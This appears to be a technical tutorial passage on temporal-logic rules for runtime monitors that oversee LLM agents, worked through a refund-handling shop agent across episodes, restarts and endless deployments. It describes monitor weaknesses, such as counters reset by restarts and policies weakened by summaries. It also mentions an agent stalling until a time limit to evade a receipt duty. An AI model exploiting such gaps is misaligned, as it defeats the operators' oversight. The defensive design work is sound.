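- The strong reading accepts the trace only if it already contains everything needed to establish the rule.

A trace that passes under the strong reading also passes under the neutral one, and a trace that passes under the neutral reading also passes under the weak one. The three readings agree on infinite traces.

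Under the weak and strong readings, temporal operators also cover the position just after the last step, where the remaining trace is empty. Every formula holds weakly on the empty trace, and none holds strongly. F φ therefore holds weakly on every finite trace, because φ holds weakly just after the end. G φ never holds strongly on a finite trace, because φ does not hold strongly at that position. Negation switches the two readings, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly.

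| Rule | Trace | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ¬refund W approve | login, lookup | true | true | false |
| A | login, lookup, approve | true | true | true |
| A | login, lookup, refund | false | false | false |
| B: G(refund → F receipt) | approve, refund, logout | true | false | false |
| B | approve, refund, receipt | true | true | false |

On every finite trace, rule B is true under the weak reading and false under the strong reading, even when the receipt has arrived. Neither reading can distinguish an agent that sends receipts from one that doesn't. The strong reading suits a test that should run until it has confirmed a particular output, such as F receipt. For a rule that begins with G, no finite log can contain enough evidence to satisfy the strong reading.

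These readings depend on evidence in the trace, whereas the four verdicts depend on all possible continuations, so the results can differ. For example, G(refund → F false) requires something impossible after each refund, so in effect it bans refunds. After a refund, the rule is permanently violated, but it still holds under the weak reading because F false holds weakly on a cut-off trace. Eisner and colleagues accept such cases. An alternative definition, based on whether the cut-off trace has a compliant continuation, would treat the rule as a ban on refunds, but automatic verification would require much more computation when such cut-offs are nested.

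They define the readings separately mainly so that an engineer doesn't have to replace U with W in a specification just because one test is a short simulation. The shop can likewise keep one version of rule B and apply the neutral reading to finished episodes and the weak reading to interrupted ones.

It can also put the choice into the rule itself. Eisner and colleagues add an operator, φ trunc_w b, which is true if φ holds on the whole trace, or if b occurs at some step and φ holds weakly on the steps before it. If φ is rule B and b is "timeout", the combined rule allows a missing receipt when the episode ends in a timeout, but not when it ends in an ordinary logout. The timeout should have its own step in the log, since the weak reading ignores anything else that happens at that step.

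### Finished episodes and time limits

To apply the right reading, the monitor needs a log that records why the episode ended. Reinforcement-learning software, which trains agents by rewarding them for what they do, had to make the same distinction. Many training environments stop an agent after a fixed number of steps. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, one purpose is to prevent an agent from wandering in circles forever. Gymnasium is a widely used library of such environments. Its predecessor, Gym, marked the end of every episode with a single flag, "done". Since version 0.26, there have been two flags, "terminated" for when the task itself ended, in success or failure, and "truncated" for when an outside limit cut the episode off.

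The distinction matters because many training methods estimate the value of a situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. They update the estimate after each step towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × estimated value of the next situation

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and "terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. Using the estimate for the next situation in this way is called bootstrapping. The formula drops the last term when the task has ended, because there is no future reward, but has to keep it after a time limit, because the task could have continued. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the version with "done" in place of "terminated" as an example of a mistake, because it drops the term in both cases.

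Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a task without an end, and γ is 0.99. The true value of every situation is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit stops the agent, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but treating the limit as "done" gives 1. The situation at the limit may look exactly like earlier ones, so the agent gets contradictory targets for them and its estimates come out too low. The opposite mistake, treating a real end as a time limit, adds reward that the agent can never collect.

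The monitor can also give a wrong verdict if it confuses a finished episode with one that was cut off. If a time limit stops the agent directly after a refund and the monitor treats the episode as finished, it reports a violation of rule B although the agent had no chance to send the receipt. If the agent logs out for good without sending the receipt and the monitor treats the episode as cut off, it doesn't report the violation.

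Two flags may be too few for a deployed agent. Its run can also end because the program crashed or because an operator or monitor stopped it. In one of the set-ups that Elkoussy and Perez test, the monitor ends a run after repeated violations of the same rule. If it does so between a refund and its receipt, the monitor has prevented the agent from complying with rule B. Counting the missing receipt as another violation would blame the agent for the monitor's intervention. A log should therefore record the cause of each ending as an event, and the rule writer should decide which reading applies to each cause.

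But excusing every time limit creates a loophole, because an agent could avoid a duty by repeating lookups until the limit stops it. A reviewer can check for this by counting the steps between the refund and the cut-off. A cut-off one step after the refund suggests bad luck, but an agent that made fifty lookups in between probably had time to send a receipt.

### Why halting enforces only safety properties

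So far the monitor has mostly reported on rule B. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why it can't enforce the rule by stopping the agent. The paper considers monitors that observe a program's steps and terminate it if it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and operating systems' access checks work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead, so any policy it can enforce must meet three conditions.

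1. The policy has to judge each run on its own. A ban on leaking information does not, because whether an output depends on a secret shows only when one compares the run with other possible runs.
2. If a finite run violates the policy, all its continuations must violate it too. The monitor can't let a violation stand in the hope that a later step will repair it, because the program might stop before then.
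3. The monitor must be able to reject every violating run after finitely many steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Rule B fails the second condition on finite traces, since the trace "refund" violates the rule but "refund, receipt" does not. On infinite traces it fails the third, because the receipt could still come after any finite number of steps.

A monitor could still guarantee rule B by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on all refunds or, in the extreme case, on all actions. Schneider notes that this always works in principle but may be useless in practice, because the stricter rule also stops runs that comply with rule B.

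Several monitors running side by side enforce the conjunction of their policies, so the shop can give rules A, C and D separate monitors and add or remove one without changing the others.

Halting the agent can enforce only safety properties, and Schneider adds that it can't enforce all of them. For example, Rule B with a 24-hour deadline is a safety property, but halting the agent at hour 23 doesn't stop the clock, so the violation still occurs an hour later. If the deadline is counted in the agent's own steps, halting does prevent the agent from passing it, although the customer still has no receipt.

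More powerful monitors can suppress individual actions and insert new ones, as in the work by Ligatti and others that Basin (2012) mentions. Such a monitor could send the receipt itself if it had access to the mail system and the refund details.

### Four ways to handle an open obligation

A rule writer can choose among four policies for obligations still open when a run is about to end: fail the run, excuse it, refuse to let it end, or set an earlier deadline.

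Under LTLf and ContrAgent's final value, a run that ends without the receipt fails. This is the natural choice when the agent decides when to stop, since it could have sent the receipt first. It is unfair to the agent if something outside its control prevented the receipt. The contract's writer can allow for this by adding an assumption, for example that the mail system works, so that a mail failure makes the contract IDLE instead of FAIL.

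Excusing the run corresponds to the weak reading and suits crashes and outside interruptions. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2023) extends this reading to formulas with past operators and uses it for software components that may stop running for good. In one example, a component tries to send a message over a network. Its rule doesn't force it to keep running, but a rule for the whole system requires that each message either arrive or be reported as failed. If the sender stops, another component has to report the failure.

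The shop could arrange its rules in the same way. A crash would excuse the agent, but a rule for the whole system would require a supervising program to list every refund without a receipt. Without that rule, the customer might never get a receipt after a crash.

Refusing to end turns the open obligation into a precondition for stopping. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use this approach for agents that follow written company procedures, such as those for booking business trips. The agent ends its work with a call named "done", and MENTOR blocks this call while an obligation is open. It also tells the agent which call would make progress, because an agent that only learns that its call was blocked may keep repeating it. The shop can apply the same idea to logouts with a past formula:

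G(logout → ¬(¬receipt S (refund ∧ ¬receipt)))

This is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. On the example trace, the monitor would block the logout at step 5, and the agent could send the receipt and then log out. The formula is equivalent to rule B if the only logout comes at the last step. It is stricter if a trace contains several logouts, because every receipt has to come before the next logout.

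The refusal can't prevent a crash or a time limit, and it doesn't produce the receipt. If the mail system is down, the agent can neither comply nor stop. A second way to discharge the obligation, such as handing the case to a human, keeps the agent from getting stuck. Detecting the problem before the refund is better still. MENTOR treats the procedure as a game between the agent and its environment, and marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It would therefore block a refund if no possible course of events afterward could produce a receipt.

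If a rule has a deadline, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the deadline passes, without waiting for the episode to end. Schneider gives the example of a policy that nobody is denied the use of a resource forever, which becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum waiting time.

The shortest deadline is the agent's next action, as in G(refund → X receipt). After a refund, ContrAgent prompts the agent to make the required call next and rejects any other call. The choice of operator still matters if the session ends right after the refund, because the rule fails with the strong X but holds with WX.

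A longer deadline can also fall after the session ends. If the shop allows 24 hours for a receipt and the agent logs out two hours after the refund, the agent has not yet missed the deadline. Someone still has to send the receipt in the remaining 22 hours, and a monitor that deletes its one bit of memory at logout will not detect a missed deadline.

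## Carry rules across restarted sessions

If a receipt falls due 22 hours after the agent logs out, neither that session nor the next one contains everything needed to check the rule. A rule writer can cover such cases by treating the deployment as one trace, with its sessions joined end to end. Joining hides the boundaries between sessions, so the trace needs a marker, r, that is true only at the first step of each session.

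Every session can comply with rule C while the joined trace violates it. For example, if the agent issues three refunds to the same customer in each of five sessions, the joined trace contains fifteen refunds. A session can also violate rule A while the joined trace complies. Suppose the first session is "login, approve, logout" and the second is "login, refund, logout". The second session violates the rule because it contains no approval, but the joined trace complies because the approval in the first session precedes the refund.

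A monitor that loses its record of past events in a restart blocks too much if those events granted permissions, and too little if they used up an allowance. Under rule A, an approval permits later refunds, so without a record of the approval the monitor blocks refunds it should allow. Under rule C, each refund uses up part of an allowance, so without a record of earlier refunds the monitor restores the full allowance and lets too many through.

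### Operators limited to one session

With the marker, a formula about the joined trace can refer to the current session only:

- "Once in this session p" is ¬r S p.
- "Always for the rest of this session p" is p ∧ WX(p W r).
- "Eventually in this session p" is p ∨ X(¬r U (p ∧ ¬r)).

The next table evaluates them on the two sessions above. The last column applies the second operator to ¬refund.

| Step | Event | r | O approve | Once in this session: approve | F refund | Eventually in this session: refund | Rest of this session: ¬refund |
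|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | login | true | false | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | approve | false | true | true | true | false | true |
| 3 | logout | false | true | true | true | false | true |
| 4 | login | true | true | false | true | true | false |
| 5 | refund | false | true | false | true | true | false |
| 6 | logout | false | true | false | false | false | true |

At step 5, O approve is true because approval was given in the first session, but "once in this session" is false. The refund therefore satisfies G(refund → O approve) but violates G(refund → (¬r S approve)).

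Each part of the future operators prevents an error. The simpler formula p W r doesn't work for "always for the rest of this session" because r is already true at the first step of a session, which makes p W r true there whatever p is. A rule that starts at the restart would therefore check nothing. The version with WX requires p at the current step and checks for a restart only from the next step on. In the third operator, the second ¬r excludes the first step of the next session. Without it, a receipt at that step would count toward the previous session.

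Rule D shows why a crash matters. Its past form, G(lookup → (¬logout S login)), relies on a logout to end the login. Suppose the agent logs in and crashes, and its first action after the restart is a lookup. The joined trace contains no logout, so the formula treats the agent as logged in. This version ends the login at the restart:

G(lookup → ((¬logout ∧ ¬r) S login))

A login at the first step of a session still counts, because "since" checks ¬r only at the steps after the login.

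### Formulas for rule C

The past form of rule C given earlier uses Y O for "at an earlier step", so it counts refunds over the whole joined trace. A limit per session needs "at an earlier step of this session", which is ¬r ∧ Y(¬r S φ). With E φ as an abbreviation for this formula, the rule becomes

G ∀c (refund(c) → ¬E(refund(c) ∧ E(refund(c) ∧ E refund(c))))

The first ¬r in E is necessary because Y alone would step back from the start of one session into the previous one.

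A tool that accepts only future operators can check the limit for the whole deployment with this formula, judged at the first step:

∀c ¬F(refund(c) ∧ X F(refund(c) ∧ X F(refund(c) ∧ X F refund(c))))

This formula requires that no customer receive refunds at four different steps. Both formulas count steps, so two refunds to the same customer in one step count as one. They also grow with the limit, so a limit of fifty refunds would need fifty nested operators. A counter outside the formula, as in ContrAgent, is more practical. But Xiao and colleagues define ContrAgent's counters as "session counters" that start from initial values. If they start at zero in every session, the agent can pay all fifteen refunds.

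A third reading of rule C limits refunds within a period, such as three in any 30 days. The monitor stores the times of each customer's last three refunds and blocks another while the oldest of the three is less than 30 days old. A shop may prefer this reading because a lifetime limit eventually denies refunds to its most loyal customers. Restarts don't affect the limit as long as the monitor keeps the stored times.

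### An operator that discards the past

Limiting every operator in a long rule to the current session is laborious, and missing one changes the rule. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995), in *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*, proposed an operator that cuts off the past for a whole formula. N φ, read as "from now on φ", is true at a step if φ would be true there after deleting all earlier steps.

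Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, explain it with an alarm that should ring only if there has been a problem. The alarm has a reset button, and a problem from before the reset should no longer justify an alarm. G(reset → G(alarm → O problem)) does not express this, because O still finds the old problem. G(reset → N G(alarm → O problem)) does. For the shop, the corresponding rule is

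G(r → N G(refund → O approve))

On the two-session trace, N deletes steps 1 to 3 at the second restart. The refund at step 5 then has no approval before it, so the rule is false.

N deletes the past but leaves the future unlimited, which matters for rule C. Let γ stand for the condition inside the past form, "if this is a refund to customer c, c has not already received three". G(r → N G γ) looks like a limit per session. However, r is true at the first step of the deployment, where there is no past to delete, so G γ counts from there through all later sessions. The formula therefore still limits the whole deployment to three refunds per customer. A limit per session also has to stop at the next restart:

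G(r → N(γ ∧ WX(γ W r)))

Rule A does not need this addition. Several restarts may apply the rule to the same refund, but the latest restart is the strictest because it leaves the least history.

N can also be used to tell when one form of a rule can replace another. Two formulas are initially equivalent exactly when putting N in front of both makes them globally equivalent, and N has no effect on a formula without past operators. The shop can therefore rewrite N G(refund → O approve) as ¬refund W approve, even inside a larger rule. The same method removes N from any formula, so N adds no expressive power.

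N can shorten formulas considerably, though. Putting G N in front of the earlier rule about n account settings and a payment lock makes that rule compare every pair of steps, instead of each step with the first. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that expressing the new rule without N requires a formula of exponential length, even with past operators.

N makes formulas shorter, but some checks on them can take more memory. In LTL, with or without past operators, the memory needed to check whether any trace can satisfy a formula, or whether all runs of a system model satisfy it, grows polynomially with the formula's length. With N, it can grow exponentially, even when the formula has only a single N inside one G. Checking one given trace still takes only polynomial time. N is therefore practical for auditing a log, but proving in advance that an agent's design complies can take much more memory.

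### Scopes with an opening and a closing event

A session is one example of a scope, meaning the part of a trace in which a rule applies. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, distinguish five:

- global: the whole trace
- before R: up to the event R
- after Q: from the event Q onward
- between Q and R: from Q up to R, if R comes
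- after Q until R: from Q up to R, or to the end if R never comes

When the delimiters are conditions on states, a scope includes the state where its opening delimiter holds but not the state where its closing delimiter holds. This fits the restart marker r, because the step at which r is true belongs to the session it opens.

The last two scopes differ only when the closing event never comes. Suppose the shop suspends refunds from a security alert until someone clears it, and also wants the agent to report the alert during that time. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the online catalogue that goes with the paper, gives these formulas, here with the shop's events filled in:

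| Rule | Between alert and clear | After alert until clear |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | G((alert ∧ ¬clear ∧ F clear) → (¬refund U clear)) | G((alert ∧ ¬clear) → (¬refund W clear)) |
| A report | G((alert ∧ ¬clear) → (¬clear W (report ∧ ¬clear))) | G((alert ∧ ¬clear) → (¬clear U (report ∧ ¬clear))) |

In the episode "alert, refund, logout", nobody clears the alert. The "between" version of the refund rule is true because its condition F clear is false, while the "after-until" version is false. Similarly, if nobody clears the alert and the agent never reports it, the "between" version of the report rule is true and the "after-until" version is false.

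"Between" is also a poor choice for a monitor that blocks actions. A refund proposed after the alert becomes a violation only when somebody clears the alert. By then the agent has paid the refund, and the monitor can block only the clearance. Under the "after-until" version, the refund is a violation when the agent proposes it, so the monitor can block it.

Anyone who fills in r for both the opening and the closing event gets a rule that never applies. Both "no refund" templates begin with the condition that the opening event occurs and the closing one does not, which becomes r ∧ ¬r. To forbid refunds in every session that opens with an alert, the shop would instead write

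G((r ∧ alert) → (¬refund ∧ WX(¬refund W r)))

The catalogue's pattern for limited counts can also mislead, because it counts how often a condition becomes true, not the number of steps at which it is true. The formula for at most two occurrences is ¬p W (p W (¬p W (p W G ¬p))). A version extended to allow three occurrences would accept four refunds in consecutive steps, because it would count the unbroken stretch as a single occurrence.

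Limited scopes were uncommon. Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and about 80% applied to the whole trace. Only one of the 555 limited how often something could happen. Among specifications written by the team, its collaborators and its students, the share with a limited scope rose from 5% before they had the catalogue to 33% afterwards. This suggests that people had avoided limited scopes partly because the formulas were hard to write, but the later specifications may also have come from different kinds of projects.

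### What to keep and what to drop

Many safety arguments for agents assume that each run starts from a clean state. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that checking the current prompt and tool calls is not enough for agents that keep information between tasks. A stored login credential, for example, can give access long after the user meant it to expire. Their survey of 435 works found more attention to collecting and retrieving stored information than to controlling, correcting or removing it.

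For the shop, the choice might look like this:

| Record | At a restart | Sign of the wrong choice in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on refunds to a flagged account | keep until someone lifts it | a refund blocked before the restart and paid after it |
| Customer's withdrawal of consent | keep until the customer consents again | a data export after the withdrawal |
| Refund total under a monthly limit | keep until the month ends | each session under the limit, the month over it |
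| Refunds per customer (rule C) | keep | three refunds to one customer in each of several sessions |
| Refund without a receipt (rule B) | keep until the receipt | a missing receipt that no later session mentions |
| Agent's login (rule D) | drop | lookups in a session without a login |
| Customer's identification | drop | order details shown to an unidentified customer |
| One-time approval | drop | a refund whose only approval is from an earlier session |

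The first five records restrict the agent or require it to do something, and the last three grant permissions. When in doubt, a rule writer can keep the restrictions and duties and drop the permissions. At worst, this usually means asking again for a login or an approval.

Permissions that depend on identifying the user should lapse when the conversation ends. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called Agent-C, which has a rule that lets a retail agent open an order only after it has found a user by email and only if that user owns the order. This is a sensible check within one conversation. But if the traces of separate conversations are joined, a search on Monday would still satisfy the rule on Tuesday, when a stranger might ask about the same order. The rule checks that the order belongs to the user found earlier, but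 not that this user is the person now in the conversation.

A shop may want an approval to outlive its session, for example in case the program crashes before the agent can pay a refund. The shop then also has to keep the record of the approval's use. If the monitor restores the approval but not the record of the refund that used it up, the agent can pay the refund twice.

Some monitors track data as well as events, and only some of their records should carry over to a restarted session. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. It stores a confidentiality label for each file, another label for what the agent has read, and the agent's privilege level. In the paper's example, the agent copies a sensitive inventory into a report that used to be public. The report inherits the label "sensitive", and the monitor blocks the agent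 from uploading it.

If a restart reset the labels, the report would count as public again even though its contents hadn't changed, so file labels should last as long as the files. A raised privilege level is a permission and should lapse at the restart. The label on what the agent has read can lapse if the new session starts with an empty context, but not if it reloads the old conversation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives each session a sensitivity level that can only rise. If the agent saves notes about confidential data and reads them in the next session, that level has to carry over with the notes.

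### Storing the monitor's state

Several published monitors for language-model agents cover only single sessions. Xiao and colleagues define a session as a finite run that starts with an empty history. In Kamath and colleagues' execution model, a run starts with only the initial prompt, and Kekatos and colleagues evaluate one recorded run at a time. A shop that uses such a monitor for rule C has to carry the counts from one session to the next itself. ContrAgent's definition allows this because a session's counters don't have to start at zero, so the shop could load each customer's stored count as the initial value.

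The amount to store is small. With the choices in the table, the four rules need the following between sessions:

- Rule A needs nothing, because approvals lapse.
- Rule B needs one bit for each customer, or, with a 24-hour deadline, the time of the oldest refund that still has no receipt.
- Rule C needs a number from 0 to 3 for each customer.
- Rule D needs nothing, because logins lapse.

For other rules, a monitor built from past operators has to save one bit for each operator that depends on events from earlier sessions. A monitor built from an automaton has to save the automaton's current state, and one that rewrites formulas has to save the residual formula. These records depend on the exact rule. If the shop changes a rule between two sessions, the old bits may no longer fit it, and the monitor has to recompute them by replaying the joined log. The shop therefore has a reason to keep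 the log even when the monitor needs only a few bits.

A crash can also leave the saved record out of date. If the program pays a refund and crashes before it updates the count, the next session starts with a count that is too low. For a limit, it is safer to save the increase before paying. A crash may then leave the count too high, but someone can correct it by comparing it with the payment provider's records.

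The agent's own memory is a poor place to keep this information. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) studies what happens to a policy when software assembles or summarizes the text that a model sees. It counts the surviving version as sound only if that version permits nothing the original forbids, and warns that a summary can keep wording that resembles a policy while weakening the limit on actions. A summary might turn "no refunds to this account" into "this account had a dispute". In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model judges the agent's progress through a workflow, but ordinary program code stores the state of each request, which avoids relying on the model's conversational memory.

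Saving everything together as one session creates a different problem, because reopening the session can restore outdated permissions and counts. *Agentao* (2026), a software framework for running agents, stores a session's active permissions along with its conversation. Suppose the shop saves a session on Monday while the agent is allowed to export a customer's data, and the customer withdraws consent on Tuesday in another session. Reopening Monday's session on Wednesday could restore the old permission, along with an old refund count. Bans, withdrawals and counts therefore belong in a separate store, which the monitor reads after it loads a saved session. The joined log also has to keep any steps that came after the save, because reopening the session does not undo payments made in those steps.

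### Finding wrong choices in the logs

When the monitor wrongly drops a record, no single session's log shows the error. In the example of fifteen refunds, each session looks compliant, so a reviewer has to join the logs before counting. A blocked action that succeeds soon after a restart is also a sign of a dropped record. If this happens often, the agent or a customer may have found that restarting removes the limit.

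A record that wrongly survived is easier to find, because the session contains an action without its precondition. The reviewer can search for refunds whose latest approval is from an earlier session, or for sessions that contain lookups but no login.

The reviewer can find both kinds of mistake by evaluating each rule twice on the joined log, once with ordinary operators and once with operators limited to a session, and listing the steps where the results differ. At each of these steps, the verdict depends on something that happened before a restart. The shop can then decide which verdict it wanted and use the case to test later changes to the monitor.

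All this assumes that sessions follow one another, but a busy shop may run several at once. Their events then alternate in the joined log, and the latest restart may belong to a different session from the current step. A session number on every event solves this problem. *Agentao*'s event records already contain a session and a time. With s for the session, a version of rule A that limits approvals to their own session is

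G ∀s ∀c (refund(s, c) → O approve(s, c))

This formula needs no restart marker. Rule C omits s from its count because the customer's total has to include refunds from all sessions. Simultaneous sessions also have to share one stored count. If two sessions each read a count of two and then pay a refund, the customer has received four refunds, although each session counted only three. The monitor can prevent this by checking and increasing the count in a single operation that no other session can interrupt.

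## Write rules for a deployment with no planned end

The joined log gives the shop one trace for the whole deployment, but that trace has no last step at which a monitor could give a final verdict. The four verdicts for episodes don't fit, because they cover only finite continuations. The monitor must consider infinite continuations instead, and it can report that all of them comply, that none does, or that the matter is undecided.

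### What a monitor can settle

A monitor can detect violations of rules C and D but can never confirm that the agent satisfies them, because the agent could still break them after any number of compliant steps. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the simplest case, the rule G a, whose monitor has no "satisfied" state. Rule A is an exception because the first approval satisfies it permanently. In general, a monitor can confirm a safety rule only if some event can permanently end its restriction.

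A monitor can never declare rule B satisfied or violated. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this for any rule of the same form by comparing two continuations. After any finite beginning, the agent could pay refunds forever without sending another receipt, which violates rule B, or it could send receipts forever without paying another refund, which complies. The monitor's verdict is therefore "undecided" at every step.

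Researchers call a rule monitorable if a monitor for it can be useful, but they disagree on the exact definition. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) require that every finite beginning have some finite continuation that settles the verdict. All safety properties meet this requirement, but rule B does not.

A rule can easily pass the test by accident. The conjunction of rules D and B passes because, after any beginning, the agent could log out and then perform a lookup, which would establish a violation. But a monitor for the conjunction would still never report a missing receipt, so the shop should test each rule separately.

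### A deadline of k steps

The 24-hour deadline that turned rule B into a safety rule needed a clock, but a limit counted in steps needs only Y. For a limit of two steps, the rule is

G ¬(¬receipt ∧ Y(¬receipt ∧ Y(refund ∧ ¬receipt)))

The part after the first negation is true when the agent paid a refund two steps ago and has sent no receipt since. "Refund, lookup, receipt" therefore complies, and "refund, lookup, logout" is a bad prefix. Each additional step allowed for sending the receipt adds another "¬receipt ∧ Y" to the formula. A monitor can instead count the steps since the oldest refund without a receipt.

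The shop gets a verdict at a definite step and can also act before a violation. When only one step remains, the monitor can reject every call except the one that sends the receipt.

The deadline is stricter than rule B. Every trace that meets the deadline complies with rule B, but for every k, some traces comply with rule B and miss the deadline. Suppose the agent sends the first receipt one step after its refund, the second two steps after, the third three steps after, and so on. Every refund gets its receipt, yet the agent eventually misses any fixed deadline.

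The deadline also gives the agent no reason to send a late receipt, because a missed deadline leaves the rule violated whatever the agent does next. The shop should therefore keep rule B alongside the deadline, so that the agent must still send an overdue receipt.

A count of steps is also a poor measure of a customer's wait. A busy agent can take fifty steps in a minute, and an idle agent never reaches the limit. If the wait matters, the log needs clock entries.

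The shop doesn't have to choose k in advance. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends safety from yes-or-no rules to measurements, such as the shortest time between a request and its grant. A claim that this time is always at least v fails as soon as a grant arrives in less than v. Similarly, a claim that receipts always arrive within a given deadline fails as soon as a wait exceeds it. A monitor can record the longest wait so far, which rules out every shorter deadline, and the shop can use the record to see which deadlines would be realistic.

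### Conditions on finite beginnings

Some rules have no sensible deadline. Aminof and colleagues designed the logics LTLf+ and PPLTL+ to state such rules. A rule in either logic takes a formula for finite traces and specifies how many beginnings of the endless trace must satisfy it. LTLf+ uses LTLf formulas, and PPLTL+ uses pure-past formulas, which it evaluates at the last step of each beginning. You can combine several such rules with "and", "or" and "not".

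| Beginnings that must satisfy the formula | Class | Agent rule | PPLTL+ | LTLf+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (∀) | safety | No refund without an earlier approval (rule A) | ∀(refund → O approve) | ∀(¬refund W approve) |
| at least one (∃) | guarantee | A handover to a human, with no refund before it | ∃(handover ∧ ¬O refund) | ∃(¬refund U handover) |
| infinitely many (∀∃) | recurrence | A receipt eventually follows every refund (rule B) | ∀∃ ¬(¬receipt S (refund ∧ ¬receipt)) | ∀∃ G(refund → F receipt) |
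| all but finitely many (∃∀) | persistence | The customer's data eventually stay encrypted | ∃∀ encrypted | ∃∀ F(last ∧ encrypted) |

For rule B, a beginning satisfies the finite-trace formula if the agent owes no receipt when the beginning ends. A beginning that stops between a refund and its receipt fails, but the deployment still satisfies the rule if the agent returns infinitely often to a state in which it owes no receipt, because every refund then has a receipt by the next return. If one refund never gets a receipt, every beginning that includes that refund fails.

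The quantifiers also distinguish recurrence from permanence, a distinction that disappears in finite episodes. In PPLTL+, ∀∃ p means that p keeps recurring, while ∃∀ p means that p always holds from some point on.

An automaton built for episodes can stay the same, with only the condition on its run changed. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the four conditions in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*. For ∀, the automaton must never leave its accepting states, and for ∃, it must reach one at least once. For ∀∃, it must visit accepting states infinitely often, and for ∃∀, it may be outside them only finitely often. Under ∀∃, a compliant run of rule B's automaton must return to the state "nothing owed" infinitely often.

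Some finite-trace formulas give the wrong result when they must hold for infinitely many beginnings. Suppose the shop wants the agent to keep sending reports and writes ∀∃ F report. The agent can comply by sending just one report, because every longer beginning contains it. The correct versions, ∀∃ report in PPLTL+ and ∀∃ F(last ∧ report) in LTLf+, require infinitely many beginnings to end with a report.

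That correction isn't enough for patterns that span several steps, as Weinhuber and colleagues show. Suppose the shop wants an audit, followed by any number of checks, followed by a report, to happen infinitely often. If the agent performs one audit and then records both a check and a report at every step, infinitely many beginnings end with a completed pattern, but they all rely on the same audit. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore count each start only once, at the first beginning in which it leads to a completed pattern, so that infinitely many completions require infinitely many starts.

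LTLf+, PPLTL+ and LTL can all express the same rules on infinite traces, but they differ in how long a program may need to construct a strategy that keeps the agent compliant whatever its customers and tools do. Aminof and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this takes doubly exponential time for a rule in LTLf+ and singly exponential time for one in PPLTL+. The worst case for LTL is also doubly exponential. PPLTL+ is not necessarily faster for every rule, because some rules are exponentially longer in PPLTL+ than in LTL, while others are exponentially longer in LTL.

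### The hierarchy of properties

The classes in the table come from Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, which characterizes them in terms of formulas, automata, sets of traces and topology. Safety and guarantee are the lowest of the hierarchy's six classes. Combining them with "and" and "or" gives the obligation properties, such as rule D together with an eventual handover. Recurrence and persistence each include all obligation properties, and combining the two gives the reactivity properties, which cover everything LTL can express.

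A realistic reactivity rule is that every refund gets a receipt if the mail system keeps coming back:

∀∃ mail_up → ∀∃ ¬(¬receipt S (refund ∧ ¬receipt))

The agent can still send the receipt after a temporary outage, so only a permanent outage excuses it from doing so. With a fixed deadline, a long outage would make the agent break the rule even if it sent the receipt as soon as it could.

A rule's class indicates what a monitor can detect. A monitor can detect every violation of a safety rule and every success of a guarantee rule after finitely many steps. Neither is assured for rules in higher classes. For example, no finite trace can show that "reports recur forever" has been satisfied or violated, as *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) explains.

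Safety is the most common class among standard patterns. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, classifies the 55 formulas in the catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues as 37 safety formulas, 12 recurrence formulas and six in other classes. A monitor can therefore always detect violations of about two-thirds of the catalogue's patterns. The share among rules used in practice may differ, because some patterns are much more popular than others.

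### Accumulated risk

In an endless deployment, even a very small chance of violating a safety rule matters, because the agent could always violate it in a later session. Suppose each session independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating rule A. The chance that n sessions all comply is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Sessions | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
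| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A shop with 1,000 sessions a day reaches 10,000 sessions in ten days. The expected number of violations by then is one. The chance of at least one is only 63%, because some runs of 10,000 sessions contain several violations and others none.

If each session independently violates the rule with the same probability p > 0, the probability of no violation in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. An endless deployment therefore violates the rule with probability 1, although traces without a violation remain possible.

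The agent has a nonzero chance of never violating the rule only if its violation rate falls fast enough. Let pᵢ be the chance of a violation in session i. If the sessions are independent, the chance of never violating the rule is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is positive exactly when every pᵢ is below 1 and the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

The sum must be finite because 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, so the product of the first n factors is at most e to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ), which approaches zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, if the sum is finite, the rates after some session add up to less than one half. The chance of any violation after that session is also less than one half, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. There is a positive probability that no violation occurs up to and including that session, since it covers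 finitely many sessions and none of their rates is 1.

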